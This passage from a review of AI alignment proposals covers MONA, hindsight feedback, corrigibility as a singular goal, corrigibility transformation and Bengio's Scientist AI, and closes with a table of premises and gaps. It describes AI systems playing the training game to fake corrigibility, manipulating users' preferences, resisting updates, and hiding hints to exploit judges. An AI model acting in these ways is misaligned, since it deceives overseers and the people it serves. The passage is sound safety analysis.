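Their analysis also implies limits to what hindsight and MONA can achieve. By the time people rate the consequences, the system may have changed them, so a converted Bob might praise his feed. This is the same circularity problem as with informed wishes. Considering only the next step removes the incentive to convert Bob, since the reward for that takes three rounds to arrive, but not the incentive for clickbait, which gets clicks now and loses users' trust later.

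### A different target

The third premise of the argument about aims is that the intended aim is complicated and loses reward when judges err. A simpler aim might be easier to train. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that a system's only goal should be to help a particular person, the principal, to understand, correct and control it. Corrigibility means accepting correction, including being switched off. A system with this goal would have no reason to hide its faults from the principal. Potham and Harms also think the goal might reinforce itself, because a mostly corrigible system would try to become more so.

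Potham and Harms's examples show how much this differs from acting on everyone's informed wishes. A system fails their test if its principal tells it to throw away all the food in a pantry and it gives some unexpired cans to a food bank, because it has put another aim first. A system that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails. A system that passed would be honest with its principal but would presumably mislead customers if told to. Potham and Harms therefore want rules about who can be a principal and technical limits on some harmful actions.

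They propose a research programme and report no experiments. Several of the training methods they suggest reward a system when human or AI judges think it has behaved corrigibly. A system playing the training game could earn the same rewards, so the fourth premise, that nothing in training picks out the intended aim, may still hold.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to alter nearly any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates to that goal. The system predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block all updates without losing any reward. It then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, without planning for later steps. Since the predictions already assume that updates are blocked, actually avoiding an update does not raise an action's predicted reward.

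Altering the goal this way challenges the second premise of the argument about aims, which is that a capable system with almost any ambitious aim would behave well in training to protect that aim. Hudson obtained corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and from language models that were given the altered goal in a prompt. The language-model result is weaker evidence about whether training could give a model such a goal.

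Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to avoid giving the system aims at all. Their proposed Scientist AI has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to questions. Scientists could use it to plan experiments. Developers could also have it estimate the chance that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. If this worked, people could do more ambitious tasks without a system that has aims, which would weaken the first premise of the argument about aims.

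Even a system that only makes predictions can influence people. A published election forecast might change how they vote, and training that rewarded forecasts for coming true could favour those that influenced the result in their own favour. Bengio and colleagues would therefore make the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world, and would have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it had no influence. *AI Safety* (2026) calls such training consequence-invariant and argues that it removes the incentive to manipulate people to bring about a preferred outcome.

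The training data would also separate facts from what people say. If a company claims that its product is safe, the data would record that the company made the claim, without treating the product's safety as a fact. LawZero, a nonprofit working on the design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the system would then face no pressure to tell users what they want to hear. The distinction resembles the one between the direct translator and the human simulator in the SmartVault example. But someone would still have to decide which statements to enter as facts, and could make predictable mistakes.

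*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, argues formally that the design is safe. The predictor could be dangerous despite the safeguards around it only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare in networks before training and that training doesn't directly reward them. If both assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Like the dispute about counting possible aims, this argument depends on a network's starting tendencies, but here the team designed the training not to favour the dangerous ones.

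These guarantees cover only the predictor, but people could still build it into a system that acts. A shop might ask it which description of a television would sell best. The honest answer could be a description that omits the television's failure rate, and another program could then send that description to every customer.

### What developers report using

The changes that developers described in 2026 mainly concern who judges a system and what character they train it to have. For example, Anthropic wrote a constitution for Claude to try to specify the intended behaviour. OpenAI uses language models to help score transcripts, according to Redwood Research's review. This lets the company check more work than people could, but it differs from debate, in which a rival has a reason to expose what the system left out.

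The work on simulated hindsight, MONA and corrigibility as the only goal describes experiments or proposals, not how companies train their main products. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, companies trained advice chatbots on how satisfied people were immediately after a conversation.

| Change | Premise it attacks | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after simulated consequences | Judges' mistakes, 1: judges err predictably | The regret rate was 23% instead of 64% in a study of 200 people | The simulator can make predictable mistakes, and the system may have changed what people want |
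| Debate | Judges' mistakes, 1 and 5: judges err predictably, and nothing offsets the gain | An argument that rivals gain by exposing omissions | The judge may still prefer a myth |
| Rewarding steps | Judges' mistakes, 5: nothing offsets the gain | Did not prevent hidden hints in the loan test | Later rewards can still strengthen a misleading step |
| MONA | Judges' mistakes, 4: training strengthens a rule for exploiting errors | Prevented hidden hints in the loan test | Flattery in a single step, and the loss of good strategies that overseers don't understand |
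| No credit for influencing people | The sales argument: misleading customers earns more | A proof that the incentive disappears | Harmful side effects, and no reward for honest teaching |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Aims, 3: the intended aim is complicated | A proposal without experiments | The principal could order the system to manipulate others |
| Goals that accept updates | Aims, 2: good behaviour in training protects almost any aim | Grid worlds and prompted language models | Training may not produce such a goal |
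| A predictor without goals | Aims, 1: ambitious tasks produce systems with aims | A proof that depends on assumptions about training | People can build the predictor into an agent |
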